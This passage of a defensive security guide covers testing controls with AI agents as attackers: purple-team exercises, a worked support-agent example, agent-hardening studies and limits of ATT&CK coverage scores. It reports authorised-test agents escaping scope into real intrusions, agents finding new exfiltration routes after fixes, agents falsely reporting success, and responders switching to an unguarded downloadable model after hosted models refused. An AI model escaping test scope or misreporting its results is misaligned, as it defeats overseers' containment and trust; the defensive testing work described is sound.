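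An agent that recognises a test may behave differently from one in a real intrusion. It may be bolder because it thinks no one will be harmed, or more restrained because it thinks someone is watching. If this affects both groups equally, the comparison can still show which of two controls works better, even though the success rates are wrong. The problem is more serious when the control itself reveals the test. For instance, an agent that spots an implausible decoy credential may change its behaviour only in the runs that contain one.

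Many companies already keep a staging environment, a working copy of their systems for trying out changes. It is a more realistic place for these experiments because it has the company's own exceptions and old accounts. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration errors in a staging version of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. AISI did not compare controls, but a company could do so by giving an agent ordinary employee access to its staging environment and switching one rule on and off.

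## Running a purple-team exercise with an agent as the attacker

Measuring a control's effect by switching it on and off can take dozens of runs. A purple-team exercise needs far fewer, because attackers and defenders stop after each step, work out what every control did and repair what failed. The exercise is good for finding faults but poor for estimating how often a control works. If the attacker is an AI agent, the exercise can also show what the agent does after a repair.

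### The exercise in order

| Step | Who does it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the asset and objective | System owner and exercise lead | One objective that a log can confirm |
| 2. Agree scope and stop conditions | Exercise lead, system owner and affected suppliers | A signed list of permitted systems, forbidden actions and people who can stop the run |
| 3. Grant a foothold | System owner | An account or machine with known permissions |
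| 4. Record the configuration | Defenders | A dated copy of the settings and a statement of what each control should do |
| 5. Run a step | Attack team | The attacker's log |
| 6. Compare the records | Recorder, with both teams | One timeline of actions and responses |
| 7. Classify the outcomes | Recorder | Ledger rows |
| 8. Repair | Defenders | A changed setting with a new version number |
| 9. Run it again | Attack team | New rows to compare with the old ones |

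The objective should be harmless, such as copying an invented customer's record to an account the testers own. Stop conditions might include real customer data appearing in the agent's transcript, or the agent contacting a system outside the exercise's scope. Giving the agent a foothold saves the time it would spend getting in, but the exercise then doesn't test the controls that keep intruders out.

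A step in a scripted attack is one command, but a free agent may act several times a second. The attack team can therefore set the agent's harness to pause when the agent is blocked by a control, uses a new identity or reaches a new machine. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) divided two attacks into ordered tasks, each with a check of whether the agent had completed it. A purple team can write similar checks for its own milestones. Pauses distort the timing, so the team should measure delays and response times in separate, uninterrupted runs.

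Mismatches between the two sides' records are often the most useful thing the recorder finds when comparing them. If an action appears only in the attacker's log, either the defenders have a logging gap or the action never happened. With agents, the second is a real possibility. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists hallucinated log artefacts among the signs of an AI-driven attack. The recorder should therefore check the target machine before accepting an agent's claim of success. An action that appears only in the defenders' records may come from an ordinary user, a real intruder or a part of the run that the agent's log omitted. After a long run, other agents can do the first comparison, much as Hugging Face used them to reconstruct the July attack, but a person should then check a sample.

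### Scripts, replays and free agents

Atomic Red Team, a free library of short tests, lets a team perform one ATT&CK technique at a time. Caldera, a program originally developed at MITRE, links such actions into a whole attack. According to *ARENA* (2026), the operator has to supply the details that turn a general technique into a working command, such as addresses, credentials and file paths. If a path is wrong, the attack can fail and make a control look effective. Caldera can react to unexpected results and check the conditions for its next action, as *Bounty Hunter* (2025) notes. But it chooses from actions that somebody has already written.

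A replay repeats the actions of a recorded intrusion. The best source is the company's own log of an earlier exercise, because public accounts usually leave out too much. *ARENA* cites research showing that ATT&CK's structured entries lack the detail needed for fully automated replay, and that public threat reports give no version number for most of the software they name. Someone replaying another company's intrusion therefore has to guess at parts of the attack and the network.

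A fully autonomous agent receives a foothold, an objective and limits, and plans the rest itself. An agent can also have partial autonomy. Mamun and colleagues compared agents that followed an expert's plan, agents that wrote their own plan first and agents that worked fully autonomously.

| | Fixed script | Replay | Free agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same actions every time | The same actions every time | Different actions from run to run |
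| Best use | Checking that a control still works after a change | Checking that a known route is closed | Looking for other routes |
| What a failed attack may mean | The control worked, or a setting in the script was wrong | The route is closed, or the network differs from the original | The agent found no route, ran out of time or refused the work |

A fix that blocks a replay of an earlier attack may not stop an agent that can choose its own route. Suppose there are four routes to a database, and an agent has a 50 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. It reaches the database in 94 percent of runs (1 − 0.5⁴). If the defenders close the route it used last time, a replay of that attack fails every time, but an agent free to look for other routes still succeeds in 88 percent of runs (1 − 0.5³).

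ZwillGen, a law firm that advises on AI, describes how an agent behaves in tests where the tester sets the outcome and scope but not the order of steps. When the expected route is unavailable, the agent may propose alternatives, try them, interpret the failures and combine tools until something works. For example, after OpenAI repaired its package service in July, agents reached the internet through a different flaw within a day of the tests resuming.

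### Hardening networks through replayed attacks

The COHORT study by Frydman and colleagues is the most detailed published example of repair and replay. AI agents changed emulated company networks, and Caldera, the scripted attacker, repeated the same attack after each change. Caldera started on one machine and already had a valid login for another and the locations of sensitive files.

The researchers ran each combination of the four attacks and three networks five times, with up to ten proposed changes per run. They repeated this for three arrangements of the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, for a total of 1,782 attempted changes. A change counted as a success if it passed two basic connection checks and reduced the share of attack steps that worked.

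A single agent succeeded with 10.7 percent of its changes. Using separate agents to propose and implement changes raised this to 38.6 percent, and adding a third agent to review each change and send it back for correction raised it to 46.7 percent. With all three agents, 98 percent of runs produced at least one successful change. Each attempt cost about $0.47 and took about two minutes.

The success rate also varied greatly with the type of change. These are the results for the full arrangement.

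| Type of change | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on which programs an account can run | 39 | 82.1% |
| Tighter permissions and logins on a machine | 341 | 63.3% |
| Automatic blocking of suspicious activity on a machine | 13 | 53.8% |
| A firewall on the machine itself | 20 | 25.0% |
| Network isolation | 19 | 15.8% |
| Inspection of network traffic | 11 | 9.1% |
| Filtering by network firewalls | 139 | 5.8% |

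Most of the failed firewall rules in the study were valid and followed good practice, but the agents had put them at the wrong point in the network or below another rule that already allowed the traffic. The result is evidence about how well GPT-5.4 mini places rules, and it doesn't show that network controls hardly work. It is also a good reason to attack every new rule, because the replay exposed mistakes that the reviewing agent could not see in the configuration.

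The high rates at the top of the table may be lower against an agent that can choose its own steps. Frydman and colleagues' examples include removing an account's right to run the particular programs that the script used. The script then fails, but an agent could look for another program that does the same job. Some changes failed even against the script because the attacker's tools included an equivalent.

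The definition of success is also loose. The ransomware attack has six steps before the two connection checks, and a change that stopped only the ransom note would count as a success even if the attacker encrypted every file. The two connection checks would not detect a broken payroll job. The agents proposing changes also read the results of the same attack later used to score them, so they could fit their changes to it. The researchers suggest trying a different attack on the hardened network, which is good advice for any purple team.

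### A worked exercise

Suppose a shop's support agent looks up orders with a read-only database key and replies to customers through a ticketing system. An egress rule blocks every outside destination except the ticketing system and the service that runs the model. The shop wants to know what an attacker could do after hijacking the agent.

The team works on a staging copy filled with invented customers. The attacking agent gets the support agent's account, key and tools. It must try to change the delivery address on an order and to get one particular customer's record to someone outside the company. A tester with an ordinary customer account plays the outsider. The defenders list four controls: the read-only key, the egress rule, an alert for customer data in sent attachments, and a network boundary around the payment system.

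The ledger below leaves out attempts that only repeated an earlier result.

| Run | Time | Action | Control | Outcome | Next action | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, free agent | Mon 10:04 | Change a delivery address | Read-only key | Denied | Turned to the customer record | Database log |
| 1, free agent | Mon 10:09 | Send the record directly to an outside machine | Egress rule | Denied | Tried the ticketing system | Firewall log |
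| 1, free agent | Mon 10:21 | Attach the record to the outsider's ticket | Egress rule | Bypassed | Reported success | Ticketing log and outsider's copy |
| 1, free agent | Mon 10:21 | The same attachment | Alert for customer data | Misconfigured | None | Alert log and on-call phone |
| 1, free agent | None | None | Boundary around the payment system | Never reached | None | Boundary log |
| 2, replay | Mon 14:02 | The same attachment | New approval step for attachments | Denied | The replay ended | Ticketing log |
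| 3, free agent | Mon 14:47 | Put the record in the text of a reply | Egress rule | Bypassed | Reported success | Ticketing log and outsider's copy |
| 4, free agent | Thu 11:15 | Read the record | New limit on which customers the key can read | Denied | Tried other tickets, then stopped | Database log |

The read-only key worked as intended but did not affect the theft. The alert fired, but it went to a mailbox that nobody reads, so the recorder classes it as misconfigured. Comparing the two logs also reveals an action that has no row. At 10:06 the agent read the record of a customer with no open ticket, which no control on the defenders' list covered.

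Over lunch, the defenders require an employee to approve each attachment and route the alert to the engineer on call. The replay then fails at the approval step. Forty-five minutes later, an agent free to change its approach puts the same record in the text of a reply, so a team that had stopped after the replay would have wrongly reported the problem as solved.

The second repair takes three days. The key now gives access only to the orders of the customer whose ticket is open, so the agent can't read the record it is supposed to send. This repair is much better because it works however the agent would have tried to get the data out. Repairs close to the asset often have this advantage.

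The team has three jobs left. The approval step now stops attachments before the alert can inspect them, so an employee approves one test attachment and confirms that the engineer gets the alert. The team also runs 50 ordinary support tickets through the new set-up. Two fail because the customers are asking about gifts that someone else ordered, and the shop has to decide how to handle such cases. The payment boundary is still untested, so the team schedules a run that starts on a machine next to it.

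### When a vendor marks its own test

Security companies have begun running exercises based on the Hugging Face intrusion. Mitiga, which sells software for detecting and stopping attacks on cloud systems, describes in *Hugging Face Agentic Attack* how it modelled the attack against its own platform. The company named four things that decide whether anyone stops such an attack and scored itself on all four.

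Mitiga built the attack, chose the criteria, ran the product and graded the results. Even an honest vendor naturally thinks that the most important criteria are the ones its product was designed to meet. On its landing page, *Stopping a Hugging Face-Style Agentic Attack*, Mitiga says it simulated the attack "step by step", which makes the test closer to a replay than to an attack in which the agent chooses its own steps. A product that stops one step of a known sequence may not stop an agent that can find an alternative to that step.

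Elastic, another security vendor, matched each stage of the intrusion to detection rules in its own products. This helps customers decide which rules to switch on, but it is weaker evidence than a re-enactment because a suitable rule may still fail to fire. Palo Alto Networks' *Fighting AI with AI* describes a better design, in which the company tested its endpoint protection in a simulated business network against an autonomous attacker that could adapt to the controls as it went. Another company, Tenzai, built the attacker, but the two companies were partners in the project, so this test was not independent either.

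A buyer could ask for a test in which an outsider sets the pass criteria beforehand and an agent chooses its own attacks, both with the product on and with it off. The vendor should publish all the results, including failures, and count the false alarms the product raises during ordinary work. A cheaper option is to run the attack on the buyer's own staging environment during a product trial.

### Blind spots

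Defenders in a purple-team exercise know an attack is coming, so they look at alerts they would normally ignore, such as those from the agents' early probes at Hugging Face. In an article for the security training organisation SANS, its former chief of research Rob T. Lee writes that each of those alerts was too minor to escalate. To measure detection, the exercise lead should run the attack again at an unannounced time, perhaps weeks later, and warn only the system owner and whoever can stop the run.

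Companies tend to exclude fragile, shared or supplier-owned systems from an exercise, although a real intruder could use them. A narrow scope could easily leave out a shared system such as OpenAI's package service. The team can often test a copy instead. If the agent tries to enter an excluded system, the exercise's own barriers should stop it, and the recorder should mark the route as "untested" rather than "denied", because those barriers exist only during the exercise.

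If the first barrier stops the agent, the controls behind it are not tested, and a summary that lists them as "passed" is wrong. To test them, the system owner gives the agent access beyond that barrier, and the team runs the attack again from there.

Another mistake is to treat one failed attack by a free agent as proof that a repair worked. That inference is reasonable only for a script that makes the same attempt every time. After one failure, the agent's true success rate could still be as high as 95 percent. Ten failures in a row lower that limit to 26 percent. The shop should therefore repeat run 4 at least nine times before calling the problem solved, and even then report the limit along with the result.

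### When the attacking model refuses

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, usually with safeguards against misuse that can hinder legitimate security work. When Hugging Face's responders asked leading hosted models to help reconstruct the July attack, the models refused because, according to Lee, their guardrails could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that responders cannot have tools that refuse to examine malicious material during an incident. The responders switched to GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines.

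The same safeguards can spoil an exercise, because the team may mistake the agent's refusal for a successful defence. A partial refusal is especially hard to spot, because the agent may do the early exploration and decline only the step that would have tested the most important control. The company then underestimates the threat from attackers whose models have no such safeguards.

The attack team can check whether the agent will refuse to attack by first giving it the same kind of task on a deliberately weak machine. If it refuses there, its failure elsewhere isn't evidence that the controls work. If it refuses partway through the exercise, the recorder should mark the remaining controls as "never reached". The team can then ask the model's developer for approved access with fewer restrictions, or use a downloadable model on its own hardware. A downloadable model may be less capable than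 the one a real attacker uses, so if it fails, the team should repeat the attack with a stronger model when one is available.

Lee advises companies to test a suitable downloadable model before they need it, because he does not consider an exception process a fallback. He says the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, which he helped write, makes the same recommendation. A purple-team exercise is a convenient time to test the model, because the defenders can use it to analyse the attack and see whether it is good enough for a real incident.

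### Containing the exercise

An agent with permission to attack one company's systems may attack other systems too. Sophos, a security company, warns that an agent testing a company's own systems may attack its suppliers without the suppliers' permission. The intrusions by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute all began as authorised tests.

It is worth telling the agent what is out of bounds, but the limits have to hold even if it ignores them. Network rules outside the agent's control should block everything not on the permitted list, and its credentials should work only in the exercise. Since the incident, OpenAI has required high-risk model code to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls around each environment and an independent set around the larger cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services such code can reach.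 A company without those resources can at least give the exercise its own package service and cloud account.

The agents that make repairs also need to be contained. Frydman and colleagues report that a routine hardening run exposed a long-known weakness that could let code escape its container. They recommend isolating the staging network and having a person review each change before it goes into production.

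Someone must be able to stop the run at any hour, and stopping it must end the agent's access as well as its processes. The team should test this before the exercise by stopping the agent in the middle of a harmless task. OpenAI is building tools to halt tests by type of agent, workload or task, and a system that ends tests automatically if the people it pages do not respond. A smaller team can get much of the same protection by using credentials that expire after an hour unless the exercise lead renews them.

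Cleaning up can be hard. According to Lee, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it couldn't tell the test code the agents had scattered around from real malware. After an exercise, rebuilding the machines is safer than searching them for leftovers. The team should also replace every credential the agent could have read and delete any accounts it created.

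### Testing continuously with agents

OpenAI plans to use its own models to test its research environments regularly, looking for weaknesses across software, shared services and configuration together rather than checking each control separately. As of August 2026, its existing security and red teams were making the first assessments, and it was working towards more autonomous and continuous attacks by agents. It was also adding decoys, as well as automated probes that regularly check whether controls still work as intended.

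In July, an agent free to choose its own attacks on the rebuilt package service, in a contained environment, might have found the remaining flaw before OpenAI restarted its cyber tests. A single agent might also have missed the flaw, since the agents that found it were part of a very large group.

Testing can be continuous without free agents running all the time. In the shop, free agents could attack once a week and after any change to the support agent's tools, while simple scripted tests run every night. Whenever a free agent finds a new route, the team can turn its log into a replay and add it to the nightly tests. The shop would then soon notice if a later change reopened the route.

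Staff who receive test alerts every day may start to assume that every alert is a test and overlook a real intrusion. The monitoring system should therefore treat test attacks exactly like real ones, and only the exercise lead should be able to look up which is which. The testing agents also need access to many systems, so their credentials are valuable to an attacker and should expire after each run.

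Using the same model to find faults, repair them and test the repairs is also risky, because it may overlook the same thing each time. OpenAI plans to use its own models for testing, but would learn more if it sometimes used another company's model or a human team. A shop with one support agent can do this cheaply by changing the attacking model every few months and running the old replays alongside it.

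## What an ATT&CK coverage score shows

A company that tests its controls every night soon has thousands of results. Many companies summarise these as an ATT&CK coverage score, the share of listed techniques for which they have a control or a detection, and vendors advertise similar scores. An agent needs only one route to its objective, so a company with a very high score can still be open to intrusion.

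### Building a coverage matrix

A coverage matrix has a row for each technique and a column for each test. The defender starts by choosing techniques, because few companies need all 227 in the current catalogue. A company that doesn't use containers, for example, can leave out the techniques for breaking out of them. The next step is to choose variants, since an attacker can carry out most techniques in many ways. ATT&CK calls each specific way a procedure. The team then runs every variant and gives it one of four marks:

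- **Prevented:** a control refused the action.
- **Detected:** the action went through, and an alert reached someone able to respond.
- **Logged only:** a log recorded the action, but nobody received an alert.
- **Missed:** the action went through and left no useful record.

The matrix below shows invented results for four techniques: finding passwords or keys left in a file, logging in with a real account, using remote login to move to another machine, and sending data out through an ordinary web service.

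| Technique | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsecured Credentials | Detected | Logged only | Missed |
| Valid Accounts | Prevented | Detected | Logged only |
| Remote Services | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| Exfiltration Over Web Service | Prevented | Missed | Missed |

The score depends heavily on the counting rule. Coverage is 100 percent if a technique counts as covered when the defender prevented or detected at least one variant, but 25 percent if the defender must prevent or detect every variant. Counting individual tests gives 58 percent for prevention and detection together (7 of 12) and 42 percent for prevention alone (5 of 12). All four figures are correct, so anyone who quotes one should also give the rule.

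NetSPI, a security testing company, criticises people who treat a product's success against one procedure in an evaluation as coverage of the whole technique. The most generous rule makes this mistake, and its appeal is that it needs only one test for each technique. The mistake is more serious when an agent can try many variations with little effort.

Some scores count a technique as covered if the company has a detection rule labeled with that technique, even if no one has tested the rule. A matrix should mark such techniques "not tested".

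### Ninety percent coverage with an open route

An unweighted score treats every technique as equally important. A weighted score is

weighted coverage = total weight of covered techniques ÷ total weight of all listed techniques

The weights can reflect how often attackers have used each technique, or how many routes to the asset include it. An access graph, like the one used for testing permissions, can show many of these routes.

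Suppose companies A and B use the same list of 20 techniques. In each company, an agent has a foothold on the file-converting server and is trying to reach the customer database, which it can do by four routes. A technique counts as covered only if the company prevents every variant of it.

| Techniques the route needs | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsecured Credentials, then Valid Accounts | Open | Closed at the second step |
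| Brute Force (guessing passwords), then Valid Accounts | Closed at the first step | Closed at the second step |
| Escape to Host (breaking out of a container), then Remote Services | Closed at both steps | Closed at the first step |
| Exploitation of Remote Services | Closed | Closed |

Company A covers 18 of the 20 techniques and misses only Unsecured Credentials and Valid Accounts, but those two form a complete route to its database. Company B covers only 12 techniques, but they include at least one on every route. Fourteen of the 20 techniques, such as phishing, are not on any route from this foothold. A covers all 14 and B covers nine.

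To weight the techniques by use, suppose attackers in past intrusions used Valid Accounts 30 times, Unsecured Credentials 25 times, Remote Services 15 times, Brute Force and Exploitation of Remote Services 10 times each, and each of the other techniques 5 times.

| Measure | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 90% | 60% |
| Weighted by past use | 67% | 55% |
| Weighted by number of routes | 57% | 57% |
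| Routes closed | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Can the agent reach the database? | Yes | No |

Weighting reduces A's lead and then removes it, but even the third score doesn't show that one company is open and the other closed. Different weights could put B ahead in this example, but no set of weights works in general. Suppose one route needs techniques a and b, and another needs c and d. Covering a and c, or b and d, closes both routes. Covering a and b, or c and d, leaves one route open. The two good choices have the same combined weight as the two bad ones, because each pair of choices includes all four techniques once. A weighted score therefore can't place both good choices above both bad ones.

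The defender should instead list the routes and report which are open, although the list will contain only the routes someone has thought of. If the agent finds a fifth route that uses techniques B doesn't cover, A's broader coverage may be more useful. B also depends heavily on its control over Valid Accounts, since two routes open if that control fails.

### How security products use the labels

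Virkud, Inam and colleagues studied the October 2022 detection rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (USENIX Security, 2024). Each rule describes suspicious activity and is usually labeled with one or more ATT&CK techniques. The products had rules for 55, 52 and 48 percent of the 191 techniques ATT&CK then listed.

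Analysts were unlikely to act on many of those rules. When the researchers kept only the rules that the vendors rated high-risk, Splunk's coverage fell to 25 percent and Elastic's to 26 percent. Carbon Black published severity ratings instead of risk ratings, and keeping only its high-severity rules lowered its coverage much less, to 46 percent.

Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products. Virkud and colleagues judged that 21 of these had no effective method of detection, and MITRE acknowledged this in its own descriptions of 14. Others involve activity that software on a company's computers can't detect, such as an attacker reading the company's social media. A vendor could raise its score by writing rules for such techniques, but many of the rules would mainly produce false alarms, so low coverage can be a sign of good judgement.

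The vendors also applied the labels inconsistently. For 37 threats named in the rules of at least two products, the technique labels matched completely in only one case and had nothing in common in 19. For example, Elastic and Splunk had nearly identical rules for the misuse of a standard network tool, but Elastic labeled it as controlling the machine and Splunk labeled it as stealing data. Two companies with the same detection could therefore fill in different cells of the matrix.

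Virkud and colleagues compared rules and did not run attacks, so their figures don't show how well any of the products detects intruders. Their comparison still shows that a coverage score is a poor substitute for measuring detection directly. A cyber risk company told the researchers that its customers often took 90 percent coverage to mean "90% secure".

In October 2025, MITRE replaced ATT&CK's detection notes with "detection strategies" and "analytics", which might help with the nine techniques whose detection advice the researchers found too vague. The catalogue has also grown. Splunk's rules covered 100 of the 191 techniques listed at the time of the study, or 52 percent. A product that covered 100 of today's 227 would score 44 percent, so a score can fall over the years without any loss of protection. Scores should therefore always come with the catalogue's version number.

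More recent evidence comes from simulated attacks. *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) describes findings from the security company Picus that defences are improving but gaps remain in detection and in defending against attackers who are already inside. The second gap is particularly relevant to agents that start with a foothold.

### How MITRE tests products

MITRE tests security products in its ATT&CK Evaluations, which vendors join voluntarily. Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes three teams. The first chooses a real group of attackers and studies its methods from public reports. The second builds tools that imitate the group and uses them to attack a mock company network. The third works out what a product should detect at each step and how to reduce false alarms. Vendors get a list of techniques that might come up, but they don't know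 which ones MITRE will use, according to Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses*.

MITRE (2025) published the most recent results on 10 December of that year, covering products from 11 vendors. One attack imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for tricking employees and getting around multi-factor authentication, and the other imitated Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. For the first time, the tests included pre-intrusion reconnaissance and attacks on cloud systems.

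The detection tests grade how much a product explains about each action. Trend Micro described five grades in an account of the 2021 tests:

| Grade | What the product provided |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing that met MITRE's criteria |
| Telemetry | A record that the event happened |
| General | A sign that the event was suspicious |
| Tactic | The attacker's likely goal |
| Technique | The specific method |

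According to ESET, MITRE dropped the telemetry grade in 2024, so merely recording an action no longer counts as detecting it. This matches the distinction between "detected" and "logged only" in a coverage matrix. Sophos reports that its product earned the technique grade for 86 of 90 actions in the 2025 round. That is a strong result for visibility, but a product can identify a technique correctly after the attacker has taken the data.

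The protection tests come closer to measuring prevention, because they check whether a product stops an attack and how much damage the attacker has done by then. *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, by the market research company Forrester, lists seven such tests in the 2025 round. One contained only harmless activity, and MITRE dropped another. That left five attacks, too few to estimate how often a product works. Even if the five were a random sample of real attacks, a product that stopped all of them might stop only 55 percent of attacks in the long run.

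The attackers also follow a written plan. ATT&CK Evaluations' *Scattered Spider Emulation Plans* includes the commands for each step of the main attack. As with other scripted attacks, the results are closer to a block rate than to a stop rate.

### False positives

A product could detect every attack by raising an alarm about everything. To discourage this, the 2024 round included 50 checks based on normal business activity, 20 in the detection tests and 30 in the protection tests, according to Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* (2024). A MITRE official told CyberScoop that some vendors had detected 100 percent of the attacks but had a false-positive rate of 90 percent, which would mean 900 false alarms for every 1,000 harmless actions of this kind.

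In the 2025 test that contained only harmless activity, products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of that activity. Forrester reports that, in the detection tests, CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced a handful of alerts for each attack because they grouped related events into one case, while Sophos and Trend Micro produced hundreds.

MITRE dropped one protection test because it was too difficult to tell the attacker's actions from an administrator's legitimate work. Sophos' *Game of clones* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in the Scattered Spider attack, where the attacker used several commands that administrators also use. Only their context, such as a login from an outside address, made the commands worth investigating. A matrix cell doesn't record that context, so a defender who blocks such a command everywhere may get a higher score but stop administrators from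 working.

### Why MITRE does not rank the products

MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations*, an older description of the programme, says that the results include no scores, rankings or ratings because the tests examine each vendor's own approach to detection. The 2025 results show why a single ranking would be hard to defend. Cybereason's product produced few alerts but blocked legitimate activity. A company with two security staff may care most about the number of alerts, while a hospital may care more about never blocking a legitimate program.

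Buyers have to interpret a great deal of data from the ATT&CK evaluations themselves, and Forrester says that many of them struggle. Vendors readily offer their own interpretations. SecurityWeek quotes a warning that a vendor claiming 100 percent is probably showing only the results that suit it, using unrealistic settings, or treating the exercise as a competition. In 2024, vendors had a day between the detection and protection tests to change their settings and try again, according to Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. A buyer should therefore ask what the result was before any changes, and whether the vendor would recommend the same settings to its customers.

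Results from different years are not comparable either. In *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025), MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, says that each round differs greatly from the one before. A vendor whose score rises from 90 to 95 percent may have improved its product or faced an easier attack.

### The large vendors that withdrew

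Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would skip that year's round, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. All three said they wanted to focus on developing their products. The number of participants had already been falling, from 30 in 2022 to 29, 19 and then 11, according to Techzine.

Clancy accepted that taking part requires a lot of work, and told Infosecurity Magazine that MITRE may have made the 2025 tests too hard. MITRE had also stopped holding a forum where vendors helped set each round's goals. CrowdStrike took part in 2025, but Igal Gofman, an engineering director there, said the tests had become "vendor theater" and that companies were investing more in publicity than in security.

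The three companies did not necessarily fear a bad result. Palo Alto Networks says its product identified 100 percent of techniques in the previous two rounds. But voluntary tests have the same weakness as voluntary incident reports, because vendors that expect to do badly can stay away. A product's absence from the results is therefore not evidence for or against it.

MITRE promised to bring back the forum for 2026, and the security company Field Effect (2026) announced in May that it would take part in that year's round. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have joined PIVOT, a testing programme run by the British company SE Labs. A second independent test would help buyers, especially if it includes attackers that change their plans.

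### What technique labels miss about agents

ATT&CK describes much of what agents do. Elastic mapped the Hugging Face intrusion to eight ATT&CK techniques and sub-techniques, including exploiting an exposed application, finding unsecured credentials and logging in with valid accounts. Human attackers have used all three for years. A defender can look up the eight entries in its own matrix and see which ones it has never tested.

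The mapping includes no technique for taking data out of a network, although the agents copied private code and benchmark solutions, so a company that covered all eight entries could still lose its data. Elastic says it does not claim that the mapping covers everything the agents tried.

Even a complete list would leave out several things that make agents different.

| Feature of agents | Why a technique label misses it | What to add to the matrix |
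|---|---|---|
| Speed | The label is the same whether the action takes a second or a day | Time from the action to the alert and to containment |
| Parallel attempts | A test with one attacker may not show how an alert copes with hundreds | Results with several agents attacking at once |
| Shared discoveries | Two agents' actions may each look minor | Whether the monitoring system connects alerts from different machines |
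| Misuse of granted authority | The action may not match any attack technique | Tests of actions that the agent's permissions allow but its owner would not |

A defender earns the same mark for detecting a technique whether or not the alert arrives in time to stop the attacker. Suppose a defender earns "detected" for Valid Accounts because an alert reaches the on-call engineer within ten minutes. That may be enough against a person who spends an hour looking around after logging in, but it would have been far too slow at Hugging Face, where agents gained administrator rights on two server clusters within one second.

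Running attempts in parallel from many machines can change whether an attack is detected. An alert that counts failed logins from each machine may fire when one machine fails fifty times but not when fifty machines fail once each. The usual test uses one machine, so the matrix would mark the attack "detected" even though the alert might miss the parallel version.

For companies that deploy their own agents, the most serious omission from ATT&CK is the misuse of granted authority. When the invoice agent in OpenAI's example tries to renew a subscription, there is no attacker or stolen credential to find. The closest ATT&CK label might be Valid Accounts, but a control against stolen accounts would not stop the agent. The company needs a limit on what the agent may agree to, and it could score 100 percent on ATT&CK coverage without having one.

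Some traces can help responders tell an agent from a person. Elastic, drawing on Hugging Face's account, lists repetition of actions that had already succeeded, skilled steps followed by malformed commands, and text that reveals the benchmark task the agent was trying to solve. These traces describe how the attacker behaves across many actions, so they don't belong to any one technique. Elastic advises using them as context for other alerts and not as sufficient reason to block something. That seems right, because a clumsy script could leave some of the same traces.

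Elastic also recommends watching for outcomes that stay the same when an agent changes its method, such as a data-processing program unexpectedly starting a command line, a program collecting credentials, or a connection to an unusual destination. It advises keeping these alerts on even when the program responsible is an approved agent. Elastic sells the alerts it recommends, and it replayed the intrusion with mock data, which shows how its software groups alerts but not that it would have caught the real attack. Watching for outcomes is still a sound principle, because an agent can invent a new variant in seconds but has to obtain credentials and send data somewhere.

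### What MITRE ATLAS adds

ATLAS is MITRE's companion catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It uses ATT&CK's structure of tactics and techniques and covers methods such as prompt injection and tampering with a model's training data.

In the Hugging Face case, Elastic added three ATLAS entries to its eight from ATT&CK. ATT&CK's label for how the attacker got in, exploiting a public-facing application, would fit an attack on almost any website. Two of the ATLAS entries describe an attack on the AI supply chain through data. Defenders can learn from them that the danger came from a dataset, so a company that processes other people's datasets knows to test that part of its system.

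The third entry is Unsecured Credentials, which is also in ATT&CK. If a company combines the two catalogues into one score, it could count a single control twice. It is better to keep separate scores or merge duplicates first.

ATLAS does not fill the gaps in the table above, because it mainly covers attacks on AI systems, whether or not the attacker uses AI. It includes tampering with a training dataset by hand, but may include none of the techniques an AI agent uses to break into an ordinary payroll system. A company that deploys agents needs both ATT&CK and ATLAS, plus its own tests for actions that are permitted but unwanted.

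### The case for measuring coverage

Despite these problems, defenders have good reasons to keep a coverage matrix. The first is that ATT&CK gives them what MITRE (2026) describes as a common language. Without one, comparing Elastic's account of an intrusion with a company's own test results would be much harder. Virkud and colleagues found inconsistent labels, which weakens this argument but doesn't refute it. They also consider ATT&CK useful for explaining alerts, and object mainly to using coverage as a measure of security. Teams can reduce the inconsistency by recording next to each label what they tested.

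A matrix also makes gaps visible. People tend to test the attacks they already know how to stop, and an empty row reminds them of the others. In the 2025 evaluations, for example, many products struggled with unmanaged devices, which are machines on the network that don't run the company's security software.

The tests are also repeatable. ATT&CK Evaluations publishes its attack plans in forms that people and programs can read, and a defender can run a whole plan or a single step. A company can run the same tests before and after a software update to find out whether the update broke a detection. The score works well for this purpose if the catalogue version, the variants and the counting rule stay the same. A fall from 80 to 70 percent then means that something has stopped working, though neither figure measures how likely an intrusion is to succeed.

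The full matrix is much more useful than the score. Company A's 90 percent score doesn't show that a route to its database is open, but its matrix lists the two techniques the company fails to stop. Anyone who compares those two rows with the list of routes will find the open one.

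## Estimating what several layers achieve together

Tests of single controls give a defender a list of failure rates, but an agent usually has to get past several controls to do serious harm. Take three layers that protect a customer database: an egress rule, a narrow database permission and a monitor that blocks suspicious actions. Suppose each fails to stop 10 percent of the attempts it should refuse. If the failures are unrelated, the probability that all three fail on the same attempt is

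0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

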